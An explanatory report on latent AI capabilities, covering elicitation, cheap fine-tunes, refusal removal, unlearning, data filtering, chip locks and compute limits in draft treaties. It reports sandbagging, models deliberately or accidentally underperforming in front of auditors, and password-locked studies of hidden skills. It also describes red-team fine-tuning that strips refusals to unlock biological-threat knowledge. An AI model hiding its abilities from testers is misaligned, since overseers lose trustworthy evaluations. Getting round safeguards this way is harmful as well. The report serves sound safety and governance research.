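# Verifying AI capabilities that a small software change or fine-tune could unlock

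## What is a latent capability in an AI system?

A latent capability of an AI system is something the system cannot or will not do now but could do after a change that takes far fewer resources than building the system. A chatbot that refuses to write attack software may write it once a user rewords the request. A model that knows little about viruses may learn a lot from a short round of further training. A computer chip that a software lock holds to a fraction of its speed will run at full speed once the lock is removed. Latent capabilities matter for any limit on AI, whether in a law, a company's safety policy or an agreement between states, because a system can be below the limit when inspected and above it a week later. Arms treaty negotiators faced a similar problem with weapons that a state could quickly convert.

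### Models, tests and limits

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Most models today are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strengths of these connections, called weights, determine how the model behaves. A leading model has hundreds of billions of weights or more.

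The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides the development of a model into stages. In pretraining, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Post-training then refines the model. Its most common form is fine-tuning, which trains an already trained model further on a comparatively small amount of data, such as a collection of X-ray images. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts the weights to reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. Finally, the developer adds filters that block harmful requests or answers, and "scaffolding",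 the code that lets a model use tools, keep notes and work through a plan. The model and this software together make up the system that people use.

Some developers keep a model's weights private and let customers use the model only through a website or a programming interface. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download and alter them. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall the weights of these open-weight models once they are published.

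A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, often against a danger threshold. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". This is hard to check because testers see only what the system did during the test. They therefore try to bring out its best performance through prompting, tools, extra computing or fine-tuning, a process called elicitation.

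An agreement could also limit the computing power, or compute, used to train a model. Training compute is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that wants to halt the race to superhuman AI. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. Models that already exist when it begins could receive no more than 10^23 FLOP of further training in a run. Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a trained model can do, but they use compute as a proxy because nobody can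 confidently predict a model's capabilities before training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name thresholds, and the level for an outright ban ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Only the draft by Scher and colleagues sets a figure for post-training.

### Hidden skills, missing skills and locked chips

Latent capability comes about in three ways, and they have little in common beyond their effect on a limit.

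A model's weights may contain a skill that the model refuses to use or fails to show. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, and possesses the capability if it would do so for some reasonable prompt. A reasonable prompt does not itself provide the skill, so it may ask for a translation in the manner of a professional but may not include a French–English dictionary. If a working prompt exists but the developer or auditor does not know it, the capability is hidden from them. To study this under controlled conditions, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. A few good worked answers were often enough to bring the skill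 back without the password.

Outside the laboratory, latent capabilities usually result from training a model to refuse certain requests. A company could also train a model to do badly in front of auditors to hide its abilities, much as Volkswagen concealed its cars' emissions. A model may also score below its ability on tests without anyone having arranged it, which researchers call sandbagging.

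A missing skill is one that the developer removed or never taught, but that someone else could add with little effort. Removing a skill after pretraining, known as unlearning, tends to be shallow, and *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) notes that fine-tuning can rapidly undo it. Leaving the dangerous material out of the pretraining data works better. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models built this way withstood fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens (words or fragments of words) aimed at restoring the knowledge. Almost any model could acquire almost any skill with enough retraining, but at that point the new training is supplying the capability. A workable definition therefore needs stated limits on computing, data, time and expertise, and should count a missing skill as latent only if someone could add it within those limits.

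From outside, a hidden skill and a missing one can look the same. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, stress that two models may start from identical scores, and that both may improve with fine-tuning, although in one the training uncovers a skill and in the other it teaches one. They propose to tell them apart by the amount of information that training writes into the weights. Before the model learns from each example, one records how many bits it would take to encode the right answer using the model's current predictions. One then subtracts the average number of bits that the finished model needs for a fresh example, and adds up the differences:

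EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L)

Here ℓᵢ is the cost of example i before the model has learned from it, L is the finished model's average cost on new examples, and EDL stands for excess description length. Suppose a model begins at 5 bits an answer and ends at 1. If it gets there within ten examples, EDL is at most 40 bits, and further examples add almost nothing. If the cost falls evenly over 100,000 examples, EDL is about 200,000 bits. One would expect a small EDL if the model already had the skill. Donoway and colleagues support the measure with proofs and toy models, so it is promising but not yet proven. How often EDL would be small in practice is a separate question, though *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) cites recent work suggesting that models already have strong capabilities after pretraining and that post-training adds little.

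Donoway and colleagues reserve the word "latent" for skills already in the model. Greenblatt and colleagues define possessing a skill more narrowly still, expressly excluding whatever fine-tuning could easily bring out. Those definitions are sensible for studying how models learn. The wider sense works better for setting a limit on capabilities, because a group that obtains a dangerous skill with little effort is equally dangerous whether its training uncovered the skill or added it.

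Locked hardware is a different case. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes schemes in which a chip would need a cryptographic key, a kind of temporary password, to perform a set amount of computation. After that, the chip would stop or slow down until its operator obtained a new key. The think tank CNAS (2024) likens this to the product licences that unlock commercial software and notes that some commercial hardware already works this way. For AI chips, such locks are still largely proposals. One, from the research organisation RAND, would reduce a chip to 1% of its performance when its licence expires, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

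When locked to 1% of their speed, 1,600 H100s calculate no faster than 16 unlocked ones, the most that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the forbidden 10^24 FLOP. The 1,600 would need about a week once unlocked. They would not escape monitoring under the draft, however, because it also counts the chips' memory, which a lock on speed does not change. Networking can have a similar effect without any lock. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that clusters too small to matter individually may become useful for large training runs when their owners combine them.

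Hidden and missing skills need different tests. To find a hidden skill, the tester varies prompts, supplies a few demonstrations or trains away refusals, but a failed search is only weak evidence that the skill is absent. To test for a missing skill, the tester has to retrain the model and report how much it improves with a given amount of data and computing. The result depends on the quality of the data, so a tester with poor data will make a model look safer than it is. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that getting high-quality data may become the main obstacle for an attacker.

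A locked chip's full speed is in the manufacturer's specifications, but an inspector still has to estimate how hard the lock is to break, which requires engineers to attack it. They may well succeed, since *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) finds severe and unsolved security problems in mechanisms of this kind. Hardware is easier to assess in one respect, because the tester of a model doesn't know its maximum capability or how hard it would be to unlock.

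### The small changes, and who can make them

The table lists the main changes in rough order of increasing cost. Who can make each change, except the last, depends on who holds the weights.

| Change | What it involves | If the developer keeps the weights | If the weights are open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed prompt or removed filter | Rewording a request; switching off the software that blocks requests or answers | Any user can change the prompt; only the developer can remove the filter | Anyone who runs the model |
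| Tools | Connecting the model to a web browser, a calculator or scaffolding | The developer, and customers who build on its programming interface | Anyone who can program |
| More computing per answer | Longer reasoning, or many attempts from which a program picks the best | The developer, and customers who pay for more attempts | Anyone with the chips to run the model |
| Fine-tuning | Further training on a small set of data | The developer, and customers to whom it grants fine-tuning access | Anyone with suitable data and some chips |
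| Longer reinforcement learning | Many rounds of attempts, scoring and adjustment of the weights | The developer | Groups with more chips and skilled staff |
| Unlocking a chip | Issuing a new key, or breaking the lock | The issuer of keys, or a holder of the chip able to break the lock | The same people |

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed the cost of such changes. A better prompt needs no training, but asking a model to reason step by step made each answer about ten times as expensive. Generating 100 solutions and choosing among them made each answer about 200 times as expensive. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. They estimated that the computing to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, cost around $50 million. At those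 percentages, a fine-tune would typically cost less than $500,000, and sometimes less than $5,000, excluding labour.

The figures are from 2023, before developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning to make models reason. That form of training has no natural upper size, so a long enough run is no longer a small change. The order of the table can also shift depending on who is unlocking the capability and how many answers they need. Using two hundred times the usual computing is affordable for someone who wants one answer but far too expensive for a company serving millions of users. Unlocking a chip is last in the table because an outsider may need a laboratory to do it, but a government that issues the keys can do it at once. The difficulty also depends on where the lock is. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) predicts that locks in firmware, the chip's built-in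 software, will arrive sooner than locks built into the hardware and be easier for well-funded actors to defeat.

The table's column for closed weights applies only while the weights stay secure. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites experts who believe that determined states could steal the weights of leading models. After a theft or a leak, attackers are in nearly the same position as the people who test the model, and they can make every change in the table that affects only the model.

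### A minimum where a limit needs a maximum

A model that completes a task in a test can do at least that much. A failure tells the tester much less, because the model might have succeeded with better prompts, new scaffolding or further training, and Barnett and Thiergart find no principled way to tell whether anyone has drawn out the best a model can do. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) calls it a commonplace that tests set only a lower bound on capability. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) observes that benchmarks, which run a model over hundreds of standard tasks, report typical performance, while the pressing question about the most advanced models is the most they can achieve. In a large automated test, a model may fail because of a refusal or a broken website that a person working alongside it would get past in a minute.

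Passing a test shows that a model can do the tasks in the test, which may fall short of building a weapon. Test questions are tidier than real work, and Bengio and colleagues find that strong test results before release often overstate a system's practical usefulness.

A limit, however, has to specify what a system must not exceed. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the example of a rule that training must stop once a model's skill at cyberattacks reaches a certain level on an objective benchmark. If inspectors apply that rule only to the model in its current form, a developer can comply by training the model to refuse, or by stopping when one small fine-tune would take it to that level. Limits on training compute can also miss capabilities that a fine-tune would unlock. A fine-tune that uses 1% of the compute of a 10^24 FLOP training run takes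 10^22 FLOP, exactly the level above which the draft by Scher and colleagues requires approval, and 16 H100s could finish it in about a week outside any monitored facility. Prompts, and tools that leave the weights unchanged, involve no training run, so they add nothing to the training compute total.

No test can establish a model's maximum capability, but a limit on AI may not require knowing it. Barnett and Thiergart argue that if the concern is misuse by people, evaluators need to consider only what people could get a model to do, provided the evaluators are better at this than the attackers. That condition is demanding, and the approach fails if the concern is a system acting on its own, because the system might use abilities no tester had found. Still, the approach replaces an unanswerable question about everything a model could do with one about what a given actor could make it do on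 a given budget. Anyone drafting a limit then has to decide whether to count a system's latent capabilities, given that most copies may never undergo the change that unlocks them, and, if so, how to count them.

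## How much can a small change to a model unlock?

Researchers have found that small changes to a model can add anywhere from nothing to several times its original score. The larger gains make latent capability worth counting. Much of the variation seems to come from what the model had already learned in its original training.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten more points on a maths test and ten more on a reading test are not the same amount of improvement, which makes it hard to compare one small change with another. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit. Take a model that a developer trained with an amount of compute C, and improve it with, for example, a search tool. Then estimate C′, the compute it would take to train a model that scores as well without the tool. The compute-equivalent gain, or CEG, is the ratio of the two:

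CEG = C′ / C

Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, illustrates the calculation. Its developers fine-tuned it to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools, using about 0.1% as much compute as the original training. It then beat GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights and about 20 times its training compute, on tests of factual knowledge, arithmetic and dates, so its gain on those tests was more than 20. On another set of questions it beat a model with 7 times its compute, which shows a gain of only about 7.

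Most of the enhancements in the survey had gains above 5, and many were above 20. Showing a model a few solved examples, without further training, gave a gain of more than 26 on one set of language tests. Fine-tuning a model to browse the web gave a gain of more than 13 on a question-answering test and used about 0.01% as much compute as the original training. Gains this large matter for a limit on training compute. With a gain of 20 on a task, a model trained on 5 × 10^22 FLOP would perform that task as well as one trained on 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban a training run.

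Each gain applies only to the task on which it was measured. Fine-tuning a model on examples of people following instructions improved its instruction following as much as using more than 3,900 times the training compute would have, but it produced no gain on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues took their scores from other papers and ran no experiments of their own. They could often establish only a lower bound, and they put little confidence in any single estimate.

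The survey is now mainly of historical interest. It covers models that had received little training beyond pretraining, and developers have since made step-by-step reasoning and tool use standard parts of training. Current models therefore already have much of the gain that a tester would get by adding those enhancements. For the models of the time, the survey showed that a well-chosen enhancement using a thousandth of the training budget could improve a model more than increasing the whole budget several times over.

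### Reasoning from very little training

In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that worked through long chains of reasoning before answering. OpenAI attributed its performance to large-scale reinforcement learning. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to get a similar effect. They started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba, and fine-tuned it on 1,000 difficult questions, each paired with a chain of reasoning from one of Google's models.

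The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. On the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, the model's score rose from 8 problems (26.7%) to 15 (50.0%). The researchers then made the model reason for longer by blocking the stop whenever it was about to finish and adding the word "Wait", which often led it to find its own mistake. That raised the score to 17 problems (56.7%). On a set of PhD-level science questions, the training and the longer reasoning together raised the score from 49.0% to 59.6%.

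Seven chip-hours is a tiny fraction of the compute used in pretraining. At the rate that Scher and colleagues assume for 16 H100s, 26 minutes of training uses about 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, so pretraining a model of this size on one trillion tokens would take about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. On that assumption, the fine-tune used about 0.01% as much compute as the original training, and less if Alibaba used more data. This estimate leaves out the work of assembling the questions, which was important. Muennighoff and colleagues picked their 1,000 questions from a pool of 59,000 by quality, difficulty and diversity. When they chose at random, or by diversity or length alone, the AIME score was around 30 points lower on average. Training on all 59,000 brought no substantial improvement over the chosen 1,000.

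The model probably did not learn much mathematics from the 1,000 examples. The researchers graded only 53.6% of the answers as correct, and they kept the wrong ones because they wanted to convey a way of reasoning. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes the result as showing that the ability to reason is latent in pretrained weights. But the examples came from a stronger model, so the experiment cannot cleanly separate abilities the model already had from those it learned from the examples.

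Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, removed the stronger model and shrank the change to almost nothing. They used reinforcement learning, so the only outside information was whether each of the model's answers was right. They also left the original weights alone and trained a small correction to them:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

W is one of the model's tables of weights. U, Σ and V hold the main directions of W, which the researchers computed once and then froze. The tables P₁ to Pᵤ contain random numbers, also frozen. Training adjusts only v₁ to vᵤ. By using the same few values throughout the network, the researchers reduced these to 13 numbers in a model with 7.6 billion weights.

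Those 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, as much as 26 letters of text. Training them raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 76% to 91%. Training 120 numbers raised it to 95%. Ordinary fine-tuning on worked answers did much worse with corrections this small, reaching 83% with 13 numbers. Morris and colleagues also trained the same model on harder problems and averaged its scores over six mathematics tests. The average rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 numbers and to 53.2% with 196. Reinforcement learning on all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2%.

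A 208-bit correction is too small to hold mathematical knowledge, so this result shows very directly that the model already had the skill. Morris and colleagues suggest that only the style of its answers had to change, perhaps towards longer ones. This would be an extreme case of uncovering an existing skill as measured by excess description length, which Donoway and colleagues proposed for telling uncovered skills from new ones.

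A small correction can take a lot of computation to find. The GSM8K run went through 7,500 problems three times with four attempts at each, so the model generated 90,000 solutions to set 13 numbers. By the same rule of thumb, one run of the second experiment used at most about 0.1% of the compute of the original training, again assuming a trillion tokens. Morris and colleagues also tried seven learning rates at each size and reported the best.

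Part of the headline gain may also come from how the test was run. The same model, before training, scores 76% on GSM8K in the first experiment and 88.2% in the second. In the second, training 13 parameters raised the score only to 91.8%. The gains on harder tests are more convincing. The AIME score rose from 3.3% to 16.0%, although the test has only 30 problems, so the model solved about one before training and five after.

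The result also depends on the model. Meta's Llama models needed roughly ten times as many adjustable numbers as Qwen to reach the same performance, and they barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues point out that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. All their tests were in mathematics. The same reservation applies to *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), which reports that training on a single problem can improve a model's reasoning as much as training on thousands. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) tested that claim on logic puzzles as well as mathematics and found that one example was enough only when the model was already good at that kind of task.

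### Does reinforcement learning add skill or bring it out?

If reinforcement learning only brings out what a model can already do, a tester could in principle find the same skill without that training by giving the model many attempts. Researchers check this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Training that only makes correct answers more frequent should raise pass@1 but barely change pass@k at large k.

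*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that, for six popular methods, the original model could already produce the solutions that the trained model gave, and the range of problems within reach often narrowed as training went on. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 word problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 tries at each, the untrained model solved all 29, though a single try succeeded only 23.5% of the time. Much of what the model learned in a short training run was formatting. Over 2,000 more training steps, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% even with formatting errors forgiven, which the researchers regard as a modest real improvement in reasoning.

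The ceiling exists because reinforcement learning works by comparing a model's attempts at a problem and strengthening whatever the successful ones had in common. If every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from that problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method in which a teacher gives a little help on a few problems at the edge of the model's ability, so that some attempts succeed and ordinary training can take over. This raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts more consistently than reinforcement learning alone.

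Evidence against the ceiling comes from longer tasks. *KARL* (2026) trained an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with tools, starting from the open-weight model GLM 4.5 Air. After three rounds of training, the agent's best score in two attempts exceeded the original model's best in sixteen. The original model might still catch up with many more attempts. But the finding fits the argument of *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) that training on small, solvable steps can produce chains of reasoning that the original model lacked. A model that gets each step right half the time completes a five-step task about 3% of the time. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it completes the task 59% of the time. On a twenty-step task, the same improvement raises the success rate from about one in a million to one in eight.

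*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 review, calls the dispute unresolved and warns that models may have seen the test problems during pretraining. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) still describes the question as debated.

Whether a fine-tune adds new knowledge or only makes a model more reliable matters less for setting a limit than the volume of research suggests. When a program can check the result, as it can with attack software, a model that succeeds once in 64 tries already has the skill, and training reduces the number of tries it needs. In a biology laboratory, where each wrong answer wastes weeks of work, a model with the same success rate is close to useless, so a cheap fine-tune that makes it reliable unlocks a real capability even if it adds no new knowledge.

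### OpenAI's worst-case test

Mathematics is convenient to study because answers are easy to mark and making a model better at it raises little concern. Studies of dangerous skills are scarcer. The most thorough came from OpenAI in August 2025, when it was preparing to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Anyone would be able to alter the model after release, so Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) altered it beforehand in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

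They imagined an attacker with good engineers, data on the dangerous subject and a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then acted as this attacker, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system. One round of training removed the model's refusals. Further rounds aimed to make it as capable as possible in biology, with a web browser, and in hacking, with a computer terminal. This stretches the meaning of a "small" change, since a budget of that size could be a substantial fraction of the cost of training a model this large.

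Removing the refusals was easy, and the refusal rate fell to near zero without reducing general ability. On questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored about 0% because it declined to answer, while the altered model beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and letting the model use a browser. The altered model still scored below the experts' 54% at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training on data made for that task.

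Hacking scores hardly changed. The researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. On professional-level exercises, the improvement was within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every model tested scored 0% without hints. Fine-tuning on another model's successful solutions, and having the model choose among several next steps, added at most four percentage points. Removing refusals could not help, because the original model had never refused these tasks. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too early. OpenAI had already trained it extensively to work as an agent.

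Wallace and colleagues compared the altered model with o3, then one of OpenAI's leading closed models. The altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests, but lower on the others and in hacking. On four further biology tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model. It was generally the most capable open-weight model in biology, by small margins. The other open-weight models had not been fine-tuned in this way, so the comparison probably understates what an attacker could already have done with them. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the altered model did not reach "High" capability, the level at which, in biology, a model would meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, and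 OpenAI released the original model.

The study is strong evidence, but only about one model under one kind of training. Its authors list several reasons their results may be too low, including small training datasets, simple tools and no further pretraining on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. They also caution that a series of open releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, could add up to a serious risk. The hacking result is now a poor guide to what open models can do, as Moonshot's 2026 figures show.

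### Knowledge kept out, or taken out afterwards

A developer who plans to publish a model's weights can try to ensure that there is little to unlock. The cheaper approach is unlearning, which suppresses the unwanted knowledge in a finished model. According to the paper *Deep Ignorance*, researchers have consistently undone such safeguards with at most a few hundred steps (adjustments of the weights) of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can even undo them by accident. One of the best methods, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material. In the paper's experiments, fine-tuning on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats rapidly disabled this protection.

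The alternative is to filter the pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. A keyword list flagged documents that might relate to biological weapons, and in some versions a small language model then reviewed some of the flagged documents. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing required, and the filtered models did as well on general tests as models trained on unfiltered data. On questions about dangerous biology that did not show the possible answers, they did no better than chance.

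To test how durable the filtering was, the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of scientific text close to the filtered subject. The models resisted relearning the subject for 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia had no effect.

The attack was small, however. It took 17 hours on two chips and used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. An attacker who used 1% could train on 18 times as much text, which the experiment did not test. The models were also weak by current standards, and the tests measured only knowledge of facts.

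A more basic difficulty is that a model can use information it looks up without having learned it in training. The filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a relevant passage. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. Filtering therefore makes knowledge hard to restore to the weights but does much less to limit a model with a search engine, at least when the knowledge can be found by searching.

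OpenAI had less success when it roughly halved the amount of some biology data in gpt-oss's pretraining. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that had not had the reduction, and found that gpt-oss was no worse at biology than expected. Halving the data on a subject evidently limits a model's ability much less than removing it entirely.

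The most recent case concerns hacking. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model made by giving its earlier Kimi K3 much more post-training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as post-training increased, although the company had not set out to teach it hacking. The skill came from security material in the general training data and from security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both for the public version and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

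Moonshot then measured the effect on its own test, which asks a model to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model solved 90.5% of the tasks without the filtering and 81% with it, while the earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement from the new training. Finding and exploiting a flaw draws on much the same skills as understanding and fixing code, and a filter cannot remove those skills without spoiling the model for programmers.

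It is not known whether a small fine-tune would restore the missing 9.5 points, because Moonshot compared two versions of the model as trained and did not try to retrain the filtered one. This matters less than it would if filtering had lowered the score to 30%. The two scores are still useful for assessing latent capability, because the unfiltered version's score gives a concrete idea of how good the public version could become.

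### What is cheap to unlock

The table shows the before-and-after scores. The shares in the first three rows are estimates that assume Alibaba used one trillion tokens for pretraining, and they would be lower if it used more.

| Model and source | Change | Cost of the change | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (Muennighoff and colleagues) | Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples | 7 chip-hours; about 0.01% of original training | AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 50.0% |
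| The same model | The same fine-tuning, plus longer reasoning | As above, and more computing per answer | AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (Morris and colleagues) | Reinforcement learning of 13 numbers | At most about 0.1% | Average of six maths tests | 40.3% | 50.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b (Wallace and colleagues) | Refusals removed; training in biology with a browser | Budget of up to millions of dollars | Questions on biological threats | About 0% (refused) | Above experts' 20% |
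| gpt-oss-120b (Wallace and colleagues) | Training in hacking | Budget of up to millions of dollars | Simulated networks, no hints | 0% | 0% |
| Filtered 6.9B models (*Deep Ignorance*) | Fine-tuning on the filtered subject | About 0.06% of training tokens | Dangerous biology, answers not shown | About chance | Largely resisted |
| Kimi K3 to unfiltered K3.1 Pro (Constantin) | Much more post-training | Not public, but large | Exploiting real software flaws | 33.3% | 90.5% |

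A skill that a model has but refuses to use takes the least work to unlock, and the evidence for this is firm. People have published versions of many open-weight models with the refusals removed, and OpenAI found no loss of general ability when it tested this. Refusals therefore offer very little assurance that an open-weight model meets a capability limit.

Small changes also unlocked better reasoning, at least in mathematics and in the open models of 2024 and 2025. It is less clear how much more they can unlock in current models. Morris and colleagues found that larger models need smaller corrections, and they expect that a handful of numbers may be enough to adapt models with trillions of weights to many tasks. However, developers have already put current models through long reinforcement learning, so the released models' scores probably include the easy gains. gpt-oss had been through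 such training, and more of it barely changed its hacking scores.

Adding knowledge that a model never learned takes more training, though how much more is uncertain beyond the small budgets that researchers have tried. Skill at long practical tasks seems to take the most. Kimi's rise from 33.3% to 90.5% took a large company a great deal of additional training, so it was not a small change. But once the weights are public, the next person starts at 81% and needs only the training for any further improvement.

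All the models in the table have open weights. The leading closed models are the ones a limit would most need to cover, but outsiders cannot fine-tune them as freely. Only their developers could therefore know how much a small change would unlock, and even they may not know.

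## How can a tester find out what a model could do after a small change?

To find out what a small change would unlock, a tester has to make the change and test the model again. The result depends on the tester's effort, and a determined user might get more out of the model than the test did. Researchers call this difference the elicitation gap. A good tester keeps the gap small and estimates how much remains.

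### Budget, access and tasks

The tester starts by choosing a reference budget, the amount of computing, data, time and skill that someone could plausibly spend on changing the model. A lone criminal might write a clever prompt and run a cheap fine-tune, while a state could run months of reinforcement learning. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2025, describes using elicitation to represent attackers with different technical skills, subject knowledge and computing resources. OpenAI assumed a budget of up to millions of dollars in its worst-case test of gpt-oss. A model's latent capability depends on the budget, so a result is hard to interpret without knowing which budget the tester chose.

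The tester then needs enough access to the model to make every change that the budget covers, including fine-tuning. It helps to start from a version that the developer has trained not to refuse requests. Some newer methods require access to the weights because they alter the signals inside the model while it runs.

The tester splits the tasks into a development set, used to improve the prompts, tools and training, and a test set, used only for the final score. Otherwise the model may just learn the answers. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports an example of this with noughts and crosses. After training on one winning game, most of the models won nearly every time, because the computer opponent always made the same moves and the models could replay the game.

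The training and test sets should still cover the same skills. In *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, the AI safety group Redwood Research gives the example of ten dangerous tasks split at random into two groups of five. If the model underperforms on only one task and that task is in the test set, training may not correct the underperformance.

### Fixing what goes wrong

METR (2024), a non-profit that measures how well AI models work without supervision, gives detailed instructions for the next stage. The tester gives the model the best scaffolding available, with at least a command line, room to reason step by step and a way to handle tasks too long for its working memory. The model also receives basic fine-tuning in following instructions and using tools. The tester then runs the development tasks, reads the records of the failed attempts and sorts the failures by how easy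 they would be to fix.

METR calls a failure spurious if it has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Examples include a refusal, a bug that cuts off the instructions, and an answer that the model submits unchecked with most of its budget left. A real failure has no obvious fix, such as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical point. Some failures fall in between because fixing them helps on some tasks and hurts on others. For instance, a model that checks every step may run out of tokens before it finishes.

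The tester tries to fix all spurious failures on the development set. If any occur on the test set, the tester either repairs them and runs the task again or counts the attempt as a success, but leaves real failures in the score. Counting a refusal as a success can overstate a model's ability, because the model might have failed the task if it had tried. METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation that followed them.

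The amount of computing a model can use per attempt has become more important since METR wrote its guidelines. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports tests with the security company Irregular in which models could use up to 50 million tokens on each hacking task. Models needed more than 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of AISI's tasks. An attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so the main expense is running many tasks many times. Later in 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* described a simulated network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break through. No model broke through it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

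Testers usually fine-tune the model next, either on correct solutions or, if a program can check the answers, by reinforcement learning. Training on solutions written by people may hold a model back if it works best differently from people. On one set of research tasks, for example, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, according to Redwood Research.

### When to stop

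The tester plots the score against the effort spent throughout the test. On AISI's hacking tasks, the success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the model could do better with more effort and the same method. A flat curve is more reassuring, although a different method might raise the score further.

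METR lets the tester stop improving the model after fixing every spurious failure and dealing with all other major types of failure. If new types keep appearing, the tester can stop after dealing with the five most important. AISI is working on a "minimum informative budget", the amount of computing beyond which adding more no longer lets the model do harder tasks.

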